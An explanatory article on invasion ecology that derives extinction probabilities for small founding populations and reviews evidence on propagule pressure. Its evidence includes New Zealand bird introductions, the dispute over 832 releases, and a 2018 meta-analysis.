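A species can suit its new home and still die out there because the first few individuals are unlucky. The simplest way to calculate how often this should happen uses two numbers, the birth rate b and the death rate d, both per individual per year. It assumes that every individual has the same rates, never runs short of food or space, and reproduces without a mate, as many weeds and some insects do.

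Let q be the probability that one founder's line, meaning the founder and all its descendants, eventually dies out. The first event in the line is either a death or a birth. With probability d/(b + d) it is a death, and the line has ended. With probability b/(b + d) it is a birth, which leaves two individuals. Both of their lines must then die out, which has probability q². So:

q = d/(b + d) + q² · b/(b + d)

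Multiplying by b + d and rearranging gives (bq − d)(q − 1) = 0, so q is either d/b or 1. The smaller solution is correct because the probability that the line has died out by a given time starts at zero, rises, and levels off at the first solution it reaches. So q is d/b if b is greater than d. Otherwise q is 1, and extinction is certain.

A population with N founders dies out only if all N lines do. If their fates are independent, that has probability (d/b)^N, so:

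probability of establishment = 1 − (d/b)^N

Suppose b = 1.2 and d = 1. The population grows by about 22 percent a year on average, but a single founder's line still dies out with probability 1/1.2, or 83 percent. The chance of establishing is 17 percent with one founder, 84 percent with ten and 99 percent with 25. A calculation that ignored chance would predict success from any starting number. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* reports that the critical range in experiments is 10 to 100 founders. If b were 0.9 instead, even 1,000 founders would eventually die out, though they would take longer to do so than a smaller group.

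Most failures happen early. At these rates, 48 percent of single-founder lines die out within one year, 76 percent within five years, and 83 percent eventually. The lines that survive have usually had a lucky start. After ten years they average 39 individuals, which implies growth of 44 percent a year, twice the true rate. Growth rates estimated from populations that survived tiny introductions therefore tend to be too high.

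Holt (2014), in *Reflections on the stochastic niche*, points out that the chance of establishment depends on the ratio of births to deaths, not on the difference between them, which sets the average growth rate. In their simulations for *The effects of demographic stochasticity and parameter uncertainty on predicting the establishment*, Palamara, Carrara and colleagues (2016) held average growth at 1 per individual per day and varied births and deaths together, from 1 birth and no deaths to 5.5 births and 4.5 deaths. By the formula, a single founder always succeeds when there are no deaths and fails 82 percent of the time at the highest rates.

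Competitors can make a small founding population much more likely to die out, even if it still grows on average. In the model of Palamara and colleagues, competition with resident species lowers the newcomer's birth rate. If that rate falls from 5.5 to 4.6, births still exceed deaths, but a group of 40 founders, the number they used, has a 42 percent chance of dying out. Without competitors, the chance is well under 1 percent.

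### Where the bad luck comes from

The formula covers only demographic stochasticity, the luck of individual births and deaths. The variance it causes in growth per individual is proportional to 1/N, so a typical deviation is ten times smaller in a population of 100 than in a population of one. Melbourne, in *Demographic stochasticity*, writes that ecologists can often ignore it above about 100 individuals, though this threshold varies by several orders of magnitude between populations.

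Real populations have more of this variation than the formula assumes. Individuals differ in age, size and genes, so a small group may by chance contain mostly poor breeders. It may also contain only one sex. If each founder is equally likely to be male or female, the chance that all N are the same sex is 2 × 0.5^N, which is 12.5 percent for four founders and 0.2 percent for ten. Even when both sexes are present, a shortage of males leaves more females unmated in a species that forms pairs than in one where a male mates with several females.

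The mathematics came from the study of surnames. In Victorian England, people worried that aristocratic families were dying out because comfort had weakened them. The scientist Francis Galton considered whether many family lines end by chance, and in 1874 he and the mathematician Henry Watson published a calculation of how likely that was. It was wrong, and the Danish mathematician Johan Steffensen found the correct solution in 1930. A year later Alfred Lotka applied it to American census data and calculated that a male line of descent had an 88 percent chance of dying out, according to Melbourne. A founder's line in the example above is slightly less likely to die out.

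### Bad years and repeated introductions

Environmental stochasticity affects all the founders at once, so it does not average out in the same way. A hard winter reduces growth per individual as much in a population of 10,000 as in a population of ten. If there is a 30 percent chance that a drought kills every founder in the first year, no number of founders can raise the chance of establishment above 70 percent.

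This difference persists after a population has filled its habitat. Melbourne explains that, with demographic stochasticity alone, the average time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of individuals the habitat can support. With environmental stochasticity, it grows only as a power of that number, which is much slower. A large population is therefore nearly safe from chance in individual births and deaths but can still be vulnerable to a run of bad years.

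One defence is to try again. The earlier calculation for repeated introductions of one species extends to k independent introductions, each with probability p of success:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each introduction has a 10 percent chance of success, people would need 29 introductions for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If each has a 1 percent chance, they would need 299. If the introductions never stop and each has some chance, one will eventually succeed. Haccou and Serra (2021), in *Establishment versus population growth in spatio-temporally varying environments*, therefore measure the chance of a first success in each generation given that none has happened yet, which is more informative in such cases.

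Successive attempts are often not independent, because good and bad years come in runs. Haccou explains in *Implications of environmental fluctuations for establishment probability* that an arrival's fate depends strongly on its timing, since most of the risk of dying out comes in the first few generations. Suppose an introduction succeeds 20 percent of the time in a good year and never in a bad year, and half of all years are good. If each year is good or bad at random, ten yearly introductions have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. If conditions instead stay good or bad for the whole decade, the chance is 89 percent in a good decade and zero in a bad one, or 45 percent on average.

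Runs of similar years can also help newcomers establish, depending on geography. Haccou and Serra modelled genes that repeatedly enter wild plants in two places through pollen from a crop. Runs raised the rate of establishment when conditions in the two places varied separately. They lowered it when both places had their good and bad times together, or when many offspring moved between them.

### Allee effects and the threshold

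The first formula also assumes that founders don't need each other, but many do. An Allee effect is lower growth per individual when a population is small. The usual example is animals failing to find mates. According to *The spread of non-native species*, males may also pair with a more common species when females of their own are rare, and small groups may be worse at finding food or defending themselves against predators.

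Predators can create an Allee effect even when the prey do not cooperate. *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a National Academies chapter on organisms in ships' ballast water, describes a model that the ecologists Kramer and Drake built from laboratory measurements of water fleas and the midge larvae that eat them. A larva needs time to handle each flea, which limits how many it can eat. In a large group, most fleas escape while the larvae are busy, but fleas in a small group lack this protection. When the model included the larvae, small founding groups failed disproportionately often.

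A strong Allee effect creates a threshold below which the population shrinks on average. Suppose the death rate d is 1 and the birth rate b is 1.5 times the chance of finding a mate, which is N/(N + 5). With ten individuals, the chance is two-thirds, so b = 1 and births balance deaths. Ten is therefore the threshold. With five individuals, b is 0.75 and the population tends to shrink, which makes mates even harder to find. With 45, b is 1.35 and the population tends to grow. By chance, a group of nine can still grow past the threshold, or a group of twelve can fall below it. A weak Allee effect slows the growth of small populations but doesn't reverse it, so it creates no threshold.

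Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, used a formula that allows for such effects without specifying what causes them. If p is the chance that one founder succeeds, then 1 − (1 − p)^N is the same as 1 − exp(−αN), where α = −ln(1 − p). In the first example, α is 0.18. They add an exponent, c:

probability of establishment = 1 − exp(−αN^c)

When c = 1, the founders are independent and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When c is above 1, founders improve each other's chances, and the curve is S-shaped, starting almost flat, steepening, and flattening again near 100 percent. With c = 2, doubling the number of founders quadruples the term αN^c. If α is 0.01, the chance of success is then 1 percent for one founder, 22 percent for five, 63 percent for ten and 98 percent for 20. The curve is steepest at about seven founders, but no number of founders guarantees success or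 rules it out.

Leung and colleagues fitted the formula to the spread of zebra mussels through 1,589 lakes in Michigan between 1992 and 1996. Boats carry the mussels from lake to lake, so the researchers used a model of boat traffic to estimate how many arrived. The data fitted an Allee effect, and including it improved forecasts for the next five years. The average predicted risk was four times as high for lakes that mussels later invaded as for lakes they did not, compared with only twice as high when the effect was left out. Mussels shed eggs and sperm into the water, so scattered animals may well fail to reproduce. The evidence for that mechanism is indirect, because the data did not include counts of mussels or fertilized eggs.

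A fitted value of c can also hide an Allee effect. *Quantifying invasion risk* (Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues, 2014) shows that differences in the quality of release sites bend the curve the opposite way from an Allee effect, because even large groups fail at unsuitable sites. In data from many sites, the two effects may partly cancel out. This may be one reason Allee effects are hard to document in the field, though almost every ecologist finds them plausible.

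### One large release or several small ones

These formulas show whether to divide a fixed number of founders, once we know which risks the founders face. The table gives the chance that at least one population establishes from 20 founders when the releases go to separate places and never mix. The first column uses b = 1.2 and d = 1. "Bad years" adds a 30 percent chance, independent for each release, that the whole population dies. "Allee effect" replaces the first formula with the one just described, using α = 0.01 and c = 2.

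| Releases | Independent founders | Bad years | Allee effect | Allee effect and bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 | 97% | 68% | 98% | 69% |
| Two of 10 | 97% | 83% | 86% | 69% |
| Four of 5 | 97% | 89% | 63% | 49% |
| Twenty of 1 | 97% | 92% | 18% | 13% |

If the founders' fates are independent, dividing them among sites makes no difference, as in the finch example. Bad years favour many small releases, and an Allee effect favours one large release. When both operate, one release of 20 and two of 10 are equally good here, and dividing the founders further is worse. With 200 founders, more sites could be used because each group could still be large enough to exceed the threshold.

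Releases at the same place in different years are harder to analyse, because later arrivals can join the survivors of earlier ones. The closer together small releases are in space and time, the more they resemble one large release, as the National Academies chapter notes. Models differ on whether one large release does better than several small ones. *Parsing propagule pressure* describes simulations of bird introductions by Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn in which one large release always did best, even in extremely variable conditions. It contrasts these with mathematical models in which several small releases did better in the long run. In simulations by Drolet and Locke, large releases did better with an Allee effect and small ones did better without it.

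The same paper reports an experiment with 842 populations of flour beetles. Each population received 20 beetles in all: 20 at once, 10 in each of two generations, 5 in each of four, or 4 in each of five. The researchers moved the beetles from wheat flour to almost pure corn flour, a poor diet on which they expected populations to grow by about 20 percent per generation. After seven generations, about 98 percent of the populations that received five releases of 4 were alive, compared with about 80 percent of those that received one release of 20 or two of 10.

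Much of that advantage came from timing. The single group of 20 had seven generations in which to die out, while the last of the five small groups had only three. When the researchers instead compared each population three generations after its final release, five releases of 4 succeeded 99 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from the rate for a single release. Later arrivals also restarted populations that had already failed. Of the 602 populations that received more than one release, 104 died out at least once before new beetles arrived.

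The experiment's design probably favored small releases. Females arrived already mated, so a group of four had less trouble finding mates, and crowding is harmful because flour beetles eat each other's eggs. Varying the quality of the flour had no detectable effect on survival to the seventh generation, but the variation was moderate and never catastrophic. Sinclair and Arnott got their opposite result with a shrimp-like crustacean, and the two experiments are compatible if the crustaceans depended more on each other than the beetles did.

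### Inbreeding and lost variation

Small groups also carry little genetic variation. An animal usually has two copies of each gene, so a variant that makes up 5 percent of the copies in the source population is absent from a group of N founders with probability 0.95^(2N). That is 81 percent for two founders and 36 percent for ten. Rare variants disappear first, and the population keeps losing variation by chance while it stays small. Relatives then mate with each other, and more of their offspring inherit two copies of the same harmful variant. With less variation, a declining population is also less likely to adapt.

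If these problems lower growth in small populations, they are a genetic Allee effect. Because the damage takes generations to build up, a population could look safe and then fail. *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* suggests that continued arrivals, particularly from several sources, can supply genetic variation that the first founders lacked, which may be another advantage of repeated releases.

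Vercken, Vincent and colleagues (2013), in *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, looked for such a delay in a tiny wasp that lays its eggs inside moth eggs. They started 108 populations from 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 mated females, gave each population either two or ten patches of moth eggs per generation, and followed them for five generations. With ten patches, the number of founders made no difference to survival. With two patches, populations that began with five or fewer females died out much more often.

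Most of these extinctions came in the third generation or later, even though the populations had filled their habitats within two generations, after which their small starts should no longer have mattered. The populations with fewer founders also did not fluctuate more than the others once Vercken and colleagues had accounted for population size and average growth. The researchers suggest that populations with few founders started with less genetic variation and lost more of it in the small habitats.

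Vercken and colleagues tested this explanation directly, and the results did not support it. They paired females with either a brother or a random male of the same strain and found no difference in the growth or survival of the resulting populations over three generations. The strains had lived in laboratories for 11 to 24 years, so a random male may have been almost as closely related as a brother. But if so, the founders had little variation left to lose, which also weakens the genetic explanation. They acknowledge that intense competition for eggs could instead have amplified small differences in the starting numbers. The delayed extinctions are well supported, but a genetic cause for them is still a hypothesis.

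The strain of wasp mattered at least as much as the number of founders. Only 5 percent of the populations from Réunion died out, compared with 40 to 60 percent of those from Taiwan and Vietnam, and the Réunion wasps did well with almost any number of founders.

### The bee *Lasioglossum leucozonium*

An introduced population can become common despite having very little genetic variation. *Lasioglossum leucozonium*, a solitary, ground-nesting bee from Europe, is now so common in North America that biologists until recently thought it was native. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* (Zayed, Constantin and Packer, 2007) compared the DNA of females from 12 North American populations and one French population. At six variable places in the genome, the French bees had an average of 10.8 variants and the North American bees had 2.6, or 76 percent fewer.

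No American site had more than three variants at any of the six places in the genome. One mated female can carry at most three, because she has two copies of each gene and her mate, like all normal male bees, has one. Zayed and colleagues drew founders at random from the French sample and found that one mated female best explained the genetic variation in the American bees, even if the source population had been only half as diverse. Simulating a population that stayed at 100 founders for generations before spreading did not reproduce the observed pattern.

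Losing variants of the sex-determining gene is especially harmful to a bee population. A fertilized egg becomes a female if it has two different variants of the gene, and a sterile male if the two are the same. With n equally common variants, a fraction 1/n of fertilized eggs become sterile males. Populations of bees and their relatives usually have 9 to 20 variants, so they lose 5 to 11 percent of their potential daughters. In American nests of *L. leucozonium*, 30 percent of the young from fertilized eggs were male, which corresponds to about 3.4 equally common variants.

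High fertility helps explain how the bees survived this. A female lays 8.35 eggs on average and fertilizes about half, so a 30 percent loss still leaves nearly three daughters before other deaths. The bees also visit many kinds of flowers, including European weeds that had also reached America, and parasites attack their nests less often than those of related species. In simulations with these birth rates, a single mated female's descendants had substantial chances of both dying out and persisting. Once they had survived and grown for two generations, the risk of extinction became negligible if the habitat could support more than 100 bees.

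Zayed and colleagues conclude that propagule pressure may matter less than chance and the traits of the species. The case shows that a large founding group is not always necessary, but this is consistent with the simple formula, under which one founder in six succeeds even at b = 1.2. The bee probably crossed the Atlantic in soil carried as ships' ballast, and nobody knows how many other females made the same journey. If each had only a 5 percent chance of founding a population, 59 arrivals would have given a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeded, and the 58 that failed would have left no trace in the DNA of today's bees.

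## Bird releases by acclimatization societies

If chance wipes out small founding groups, large releases should succeed more often than small ones. Testing this outside the laboratory requires records of many releases, with the number of animals or plants released and the outcome. Some of the best records come from acclimatization societies, nineteenth-century clubs that imported and released foreign animals and plants. In New Zealand, their members recorded much of what they released, though not to test a theory.

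Members of the New Zealand societies paid annual dues and included a governor, a prime minister and several respected scientists. They wanted game to shoot, songbirds that reminded them of Britain, and birds to eat the insects that were destroying crops. One train crushed so many caterpillars that the rails became slippery and it had to stop. Similar societies in Australia released sparrows and mynas, which many farmers there despised by the early 1870s.

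According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, people placed advertisements in English newspapers offering payment for live birds. They chose species partly by how cheaply ships' captains could get them and how likely the birds were to survive a voyage of up to four months. In 1863 the ship Aloe left Gravesend with 112 birds and reached Auckland with 12.

*Factors Affecting the Release, Establishment and Spread of Introduced Birds* (Duncan, Blackburn and Cassey, 2006) reports that people released 120 bird species in New Zealand and that 34 established. Biologists treat these releases as a natural experiment, meaning that nobody arranged them for research but researchers can analyse them much like an experiment. People released many species in one country, mostly within a few decades and in groups of very different sizes, and the records include failures as well as successes. Most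 of the numbers come from a 1922 book by George Thomson, a naturalist and former officer of the Otago society.

The yellowhammer, a European bunting, was one of the species that established. Pipek, Pyšek and Blackburn (2015), in *How the Yellowhammer became a Kiwi*, identified 25 ships that carried yellowhammers to New Zealand and found that about 700 birds arrived. By the 1900s the species lived all over the country. The societies had believed it ate insects, but it eats mainly seeds, and from 1880 farmers killed it in large numbers.

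The linnet, a small European finch, failed to establish after 185 or 209 birds were released, while the cirl bunting, a close relative of the yellowhammer, established from only 11 or 29. Both pairs of counts come from Moulton, Cropper and Avery (2010), *A reassessment of the role of propagule pressure in influencing fates*. Because larger releases can fail and smaller ones succeed, any effect of release size has to be found by comparing many species.

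### Three studies of the New Zealand records

Veltman, Nee and Crawley (1996), in *Correlates of Introduction Success in Exotic New Zealand Birds*, compared 79 species that people had introduced in 496 separate events. They used logistic regression to estimate how the chance that a species still lived in New Zealand varied with other factors. Species were significantly more likely to have established if people had released more birds or made more releases.

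Part of this result could arise simply because more releases give a species more chances to establish. Veltman and colleagues therefore compared the data with a model in which every release had the same chance of success, and found that each release was more likely to succeed if the species was released more often. Later birds may have reinforced earlier ones. But the same pattern would appear if the societies released hardy species more often, or kept releasing species that were already thriving.

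Nee (2002), one of the three researchers, later wrote that biological differences between species explained surprisingly little of the variation in success. Still, migratory species failed more often than non-migratory species released in similar numbers. Among the 36 species with suitable data, the successful ones also had a higher ratio of births to deaths, which determines a founder's chances in the simplest model of establishment.

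R. E. Green analysed 47 species in 1997 and also found that the number of birds released was the main influence on success. He measured that number by the largest single release within a ten-year period. Later releases inflate this measure less than they would a total, though the largest release could still have come after the birds had established.

Duncan (1997), in *The role of competition and introduction effort*, studied songbirds and their relatives separately in four New Zealand districts: Auckland, Wellington, Canterbury and Otago. Earlier work in Hawaii and on Saint Helena had found that these birds did better when fewer other introduced species were present, which biologists took as strong evidence that competition determines which species survive. Duncan found the same pattern in New Zealand, but also found that success rose with the number of birds released and the number of releases.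 The two explanations were hard to separate because the early arrivals, which met few competitors, also came in larger numbers. The earlier studies had no data on numbers, so they may have overstated the effect of competition.

The 2006 review by Duncan, Blackburn and Cassey covered more species than any of these studies and sorted them by the total number of birds released.

| Birds released | Species | Species that established | Success rate |
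|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 62 | 1 | 2% |
| 21 to 100 | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| More than 100 | 27 | 20 | 74% |

The differences are too large for gaps in the data to explain. Eight species are missing from the table because nobody could estimate how many birds were released, and six of those eight established. Even if all eight belonged in the top row, its success rate would rise only to 10 percent.

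### Chosen species and unreliable numbers

Of the 214 bird species that breed in Britain, settlers released 37 in New Zealand, mostly common and widespread ones that stay in Britain all year. They released the most common species in the largest numbers because those were familiar and easy to catch. But a bird that thrives all over Britain may also be well suited to farmland in a mild climate, so it might have established in New Zealand even from a small release.

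Duncan and colleagues partly allowed for this by testing the number released alongside other possible influences, including body size, clutch size, migration and the range of latitudes a species occupies in the wild. When they combined the predictors, only the number released and the range of latitudes remained significant. But the range of latitudes is a crude measure of hardiness, so some of the apparent effect of the number released may still be due to traits of the species.

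Timing may also explain part of the gap in success between large and small releases. The median year of introduction was 1864 for species with more than 100 birds released and 1871 for species with 20 or fewer. The later arrivals faced more competitors and probably more introduced predators, such as rats. Duncan found that the number of birds released did not account for all of the disadvantage of arriving late.

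The numbers are also unreliable. Moulton and colleagues compared the counts used by Veltman and by Duncan and found that they disagreed for 26 of 42 species, though usually only slightly. For 13 species, Duncan's total for the four districts was higher than Veltman's total for the whole country. Duncan's data gave 704 skylarks, for example, and Veltman's gave 391.

Some errors came from misreading old reports. Wanganui's acclimatization society advertised for 100 pairs of house sparrows, and Walter Buller, its secretary, wrote in 1888 that the introduction had been successful. Duncan therefore counted 200 sparrows. But in 1868 Buller had written that two years of advertising had apparently brought in only four. Veltman's list includes the nightingale as a failed introduction of seven birds, although Thomson had reported that all but one died at sea and the last soon after landing.

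Errors like these matter less when researchers sort species into broad categories. With groups of 2–10, 11–100 and more than 100 birds, all 15 successful songbirds stay in the same group whichever count is used, and five of the 28 unsuccessful ones change groups. Random errors would also tend to make a real effect look weaker. To create a false effect, the errors would have to inflate the counts for successful species more than for unsuccessful ones.

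A more general objection is that New Zealand may be unusual. Moulton and colleagues point out that 13 of the 18 bird studies in one list of evidence for propagule pressure used data at least partly from New Zealand. Conditions there suited British birds. The climate was similar, settlers were turning forest into farmland, the law protected small introduced birds, and people killed native falcons and owls that might have eaten them. In a less suitable country, even large releases might fail.

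The number of animals needed to establish a population also differs between kinds of animal. In *Propagule size and the relative success of exotic ungulate and bird introductions*, Forsyth and Duncan (2001) found that introductions to New Zealand succeeded more often when people released more animals, but that hoofed mammals were much more likely to establish than birds released in equal numbers.

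### The dispute over 832 releases

Data from other countries can help show whether the New Zealand result holds more widely. In 2012 the ecologist Daniel Sol and his colleagues published a database with the number of birds released in 832 introductions of 202 species. The United States accounts for 263 of these introductions, New Zealand for 231, Australia for 97 and Hawaii for 68. Michael Moulton and Wendell Cropper analysed the data in their 2019 paper *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* and concluded that the number of birds released was not the main factor in whether an introduction succeeded.

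They began with the smallest releases, where they expected numbers to matter most. Of 227 releases of 2 to 10 birds, 64 succeeded, or 28 percent, and the rate did not rise with the number of birds. Releases of 11 to 100 birds succeeded 34 percent of the time, which was not significantly different. But the paper's own data show a higher rate for larger releases:

| Birds released | Releases | Successes | Success rate |
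|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11 to 100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| 101 to about 1,000 | 202 | 104 | 51% |
| More than about 1,000 | 95 | 38 | 40% |

The range from 2 to 10 birds is too narrow to test the effect of release size well. A rise in the chance of success from 25 percent for two birds to 30 percent for ten would be hard to detect in these data. The database has only 17 releases of exactly ten birds, and in a sample that small, chance typically shifts the success rate by about 11 percentage points. Doubtful records may also hide an effect. The database lists 18 successful releases of just two birds each, and King and Reed found that most of the reports they checked of successful introductions with very few birds were poorly supported.

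Moulton and Cropper then divided all 832 releases into 38 size classes, calculated the success rate in each, and tested whether the rate rose with size. They found no significant slope. A year later, Blackburn and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reported two errors in that analysis.

One error was in the confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each rate is. For the class with the fewest birds per release, in which 64 of 227 releases succeeded, the published graph showed a 95 percent interval from below zero to almost 100 percent. The correct interval is 23 to 34 percent. The other error was in the weighting. The classes contained between 4 and 227 releases, and the analysis did not properly account for the much greater reliability of those with many releases.

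Blackburn and colleagues repeated the analysis with the correct weights and found a highly significant slope. The slope was steeper when they analyzed each release separately, using its actual number of birds, and steeper still when they also accounted for the bird's order and family and the place of release.

All four analyses used the base-10 logarithm of the number of birds released, so a slope of *s* means that the odds of success change by a factor of e^*s* with each tenfold increase in that number.

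| Analysis | Slope | Change in odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Moulton and Cropper, 38 classes | 0.11 (not significant) | × 1.1 |
| The same classes, correctly weighted | 0.23 | × 1.3 |
| Individual releases | 0.33 | × 1.4 |
| Individual releases, allowing for taxon and place | 0.96 | × 2.6 |

Suppose a release of ten birds has a 30 percent chance of success. With a slope of 0.33, a release of 100 has a 37 percent chance and a release of 1,000 has a 45 percent chance. With a slope of 0.96, the chances are 53 and 75 percent. The smaller slope describes the mixture of releases that people made. The larger one estimates the effect of releasing more birds of similar species in the same place.

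Game birds help explain why the two slopes differ. People released pheasants, quail and their relatives in large numbers, but these birds succeeded less often than other birds released in the same numbers. Suppose songbirds succeed 40 percent of the time in releases of 50 and 60 percent in releases of 500, while game birds succeed 20 and 40 percent of the time. If people release all the songbirds in groups of 50 and all the game birds in groups of 500, both succeed 40 percent of the time, and release size appears to make no difference.

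Moulton and Cropper had also analysed the releases individually and found a significant positive slope. They gave it little weight because the data combined many species, places and years, and because a large sample can make a small effect statistically significant. Their objection to combining species and places is reasonable, but allowing for differences between them makes the effect larger. Their own estimate of the slope, 0.11, was also very imprecise, with a margin of error from about −0.3 to 0.5, so it does not contradict the slope of 0.33.

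Blackburn and colleagues clearly have the better case that the number of birds released matters. Moulton and Cropper have a stronger case when they argue that it is not the main explanation. In the model with the steepest slope, the number released accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in outcomes, while the number, taxonomy and place together accounted for 48 percent. The two sides disagree less on this point than their papers suggest, since Blackburn and colleagues also write that many introductions failed because the birds went to unsuitable places. In a worldwide bird model that both sides cite, place had a larger combined role, though the number released was the strongest single predictor.

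Place and species strongly affect the outcome even when releases are large. In the top size class, with thousands of birds per release, 17 of 33 succeeded. People released 85,000 chukars, a kind of partridge, in Minnesota, but the birds did not establish. Pheasants failed in nine southeastern states regardless of the number released. Of 17 game bird species introduced to the mainland United States, 13 failed everywhere they were tried there, but ten of those 13 established in another country.

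### Whether success led to more releases

Numbers and success could also be correlated because societies released more birds of species that were already thriving. If a society released 20 birds, saw them thrive and ordered 200 more, the records would show a success with 220 birds even though 20 had been enough. A species that died out after its first 20 would be recorded as a failure with 20. Moulton and colleagues argued in 2010 that this was the more likely explanation in New Zealand. Releases might have continued after a species established because farmers in one district didn't want to wait for useful birds to spread from another, or because ships were already carrying birds ordered before anyone knew of the success.

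They tested the idea by comparing the smallest release of each successful species in any of the four districts with the largest release of each failed one. The difference mostly disappeared. But this comparison is biased against finding an effect. Suppose people released 20 birds of each of two species in one district and 200 of each in another. If one species succeeded in both districts and the other failed in both, the successful species is counted as a release of 20 and the failed one as a release of 200, even though the releases were identical.

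The smallest release may not have founded a population. The release of two redpolls, a small finch, in Wellington counts as a success because the species now lives there. But 209 were also released in Auckland, on the same island, and those birds or their descendants could have spread south. Even if the two birds did found the Wellington population, one success would not show that two birds are as likely to succeed as 200.

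Two societies reacted in opposite ways to the yellowhammer's success. In Canterbury, about nine birds had arrived by the end of 1868, and people saw flocks in the society's garden in March 1870. The society listed the species as acclimatized that year, yet it imported another 34 birds in 1873 and 180 in 1875. Canterbury's total therefore overstates how many birds the species needed to establish. In Auckland, the society declared in 1871 that yellowhammers were established and told its London agent to stop sending them.

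Societies also caught birds that had bred in New Zealand and moved them around the country. Moulton and colleagues reported in 2014 that Thomson's book had missed 1,799 birds introduced to Otago. Pipek, Pyšek and Blackburn (2015), in *A clarification of the origins of birds released*, checked the claim against newspapers and the Otago society's letters and cashbooks. At least 807 of the birds had been caught in Otago, and 773 had gone to other regions or countries. At most 425 were new arrivals in Otago, and even those were probably local.

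Counting these birds as founders would create the bias that Moulton and his colleagues describe, because the societies could catch them only where the species was already established. Thomson generally left them out, so they affect the main New Zealand studies less than the total of 1,799 suggests.

The most direct test of whether early success led to larger releases used the New Zealand songbird records. In 2013 Blackburn and other researchers derived six predictions from this hypothesis, and all six were false. This is good evidence against reverse causation as the general explanation in New Zealand, but it does not rule it out for other birds and countries. Game birds are the most doubtful case because wildlife managers often released more of them into established populations to give hunters more to shoot. But the effect in the worldwide data remained when Blackburn and colleagues left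 game birds out. The slope, allowing for family and place, was 1.21, which means that a tenfold increase in the number released multiplied the odds of success by about 3.4.

People released some birds only once, so nobody could have added more after seeing them succeed. The number released still predicted success in these cases. For species released repeatedly, it also predicted success after Blackburn and his co-authors allowed for the number of releases. Continued releases therefore probably exaggerate the numbers behind some successes, as they do for the Canterbury yellowhammers, but they can't explain the whole correlation. Experiments avoid the problem because researchers set the numbers in advance, and a 2018 meta-analysis found that effects in experiments were statistically indistinguishable from those in historical records.

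## Founding numbers compared with place and species

Large founding groups survive more often than small ones, in experiments and in most historical records. But numbers can't be the whole explanation, because even a thousand parrots released in Greenland would die. Biologists disagree about how much numbers matter compared with the place and the species, partly because they measure importance in different ways.

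### The 2018 meta-analysis

The broadest evidence on founding numbers comes from *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, a meta-analysis by Phillip Cassey and colleagues. They searched about 3,000 papers and kept 56, published between 1986 and 2016. They excluded papers about spread and papers that inferred founding numbers from genes. The remaining studies reported 96 relationships between propagule pressure and establishment: 61 for vertebrates, 25 for invertebrates and 10 for plants. Several studies had analysed the same data, most often the New Zealand bird records, so the researchers grouped them rather than treat them as independent.

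To combine the results, they converted each one to a correlation, r, and then to Fisher's z, which is easier to average:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The mean was 0.47, with a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 0.59, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that roughly 19 percent of the variation in outcomes is associated with founding numbers.

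Individual results varied widely around that mean. The standard deviation was 0.20 between groups of studies and 0.41 within them, or about 0.46 in total. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, about 15 percent are below zero. The average effect is clearly positive, but a larger founding group may make little difference in a particular case.

Cassey and colleagues found no difference in effect between experiments and historical records, or between direct measures and indirect ones, such as the number of nineteenth-century catalogues that sold a plant. They had expected historical records, which contain errors, and indirect measures to show weaker effects. The effect for New Zealand's birds was large, at 0.74, but its interval overlapped the interval for the general effect. A standard test showed no sign of publication bias.

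The effect of founding numbers was smaller in plants and in analyses that included other factors, though the statistical support for both differences was modest. Plants may differ because many can reproduce without a mate. Other factors matter because, if people release fertile species in larger numbers, an analysis that ignores fertility will overstate the effect of founding numbers.

Eleven experiments had published enough raw data for the researchers to estimate how the odds of establishment change with the number of founders. On average, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds by 11.1, with an interval from 7.0 to 18.5. Suppose ten founders have a 20 percent chance of establishing, or odds of 0.25. With 100 founders, the odds are 0.25 × 11.1 = 2.8, or a chance of about 74 percent (64 to 82 percent across the interval). The chance would reach 50 percent at about 38 founders.

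The chance of establishment rose most steeply between 10 and 100 founders, and by 100 the average was already close to its maximum. This may explain why the measured effect of founder numbers was weaker in studies with a wide range of release sizes. *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* reports a similar plateau in a simulated plant community, where raising arrivals to 100 a year produced no more successful invasions. Cassey and colleagues conclude that governments should try to keep releases of foreign species in single figures, and that even this would not remove the risk.

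### Propagule pressure as a null model

Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac proposed a null model for biological invasions in *Propagule pressure* (2006). A null model is a simple explanation that researchers should rule out before they propose a more complicated one. This one assumes that species and habitats differ only in how many individuals arrive. If that assumption can account for a pattern, the pattern is not evidence that a particular trait helps species invade.

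They illustrate the danger with an imaginary case in which 15 percent of introduced species establish, whatever their traits. If gardeners import mostly plants with large flowers, the foreign plants that establish will tend to have larger flowers than native plants. A botanist might infer that large flowers help a plant invade by attracting more pollinators, when the flowers only made people more likely to buy it. Something like this seems to have happened with flowering rush around the Great Lakes. The widespread form has larger flowers than the rarer form but produces very few viable seeds, and it probably spread because people planted it more.

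Colautti and colleagues scanned about 1,000 abstracts and found 242 studies that compared species or habitats. Only 70 of these, or 29 percent, had considered propagule pressure. Propagule pressure was positively associated with success in 55 of 64 comparisons and negatively associated in none. Only a few other characteristics gave consistent results, among them high reproductive output in species, and disturbance and plentiful resources in habitats.

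This evidence is weaker than the meta-analysis because Colautti and colleagues counted results without measuring effect sizes, and they used only abstracts, where researchers often leave out factors that made no difference. Many traits had too few studies to test. Disturbance had a positive association in 46 of 63 comparisons, or 73 percent, which is fairly close to the 86 percent for propagule pressure.

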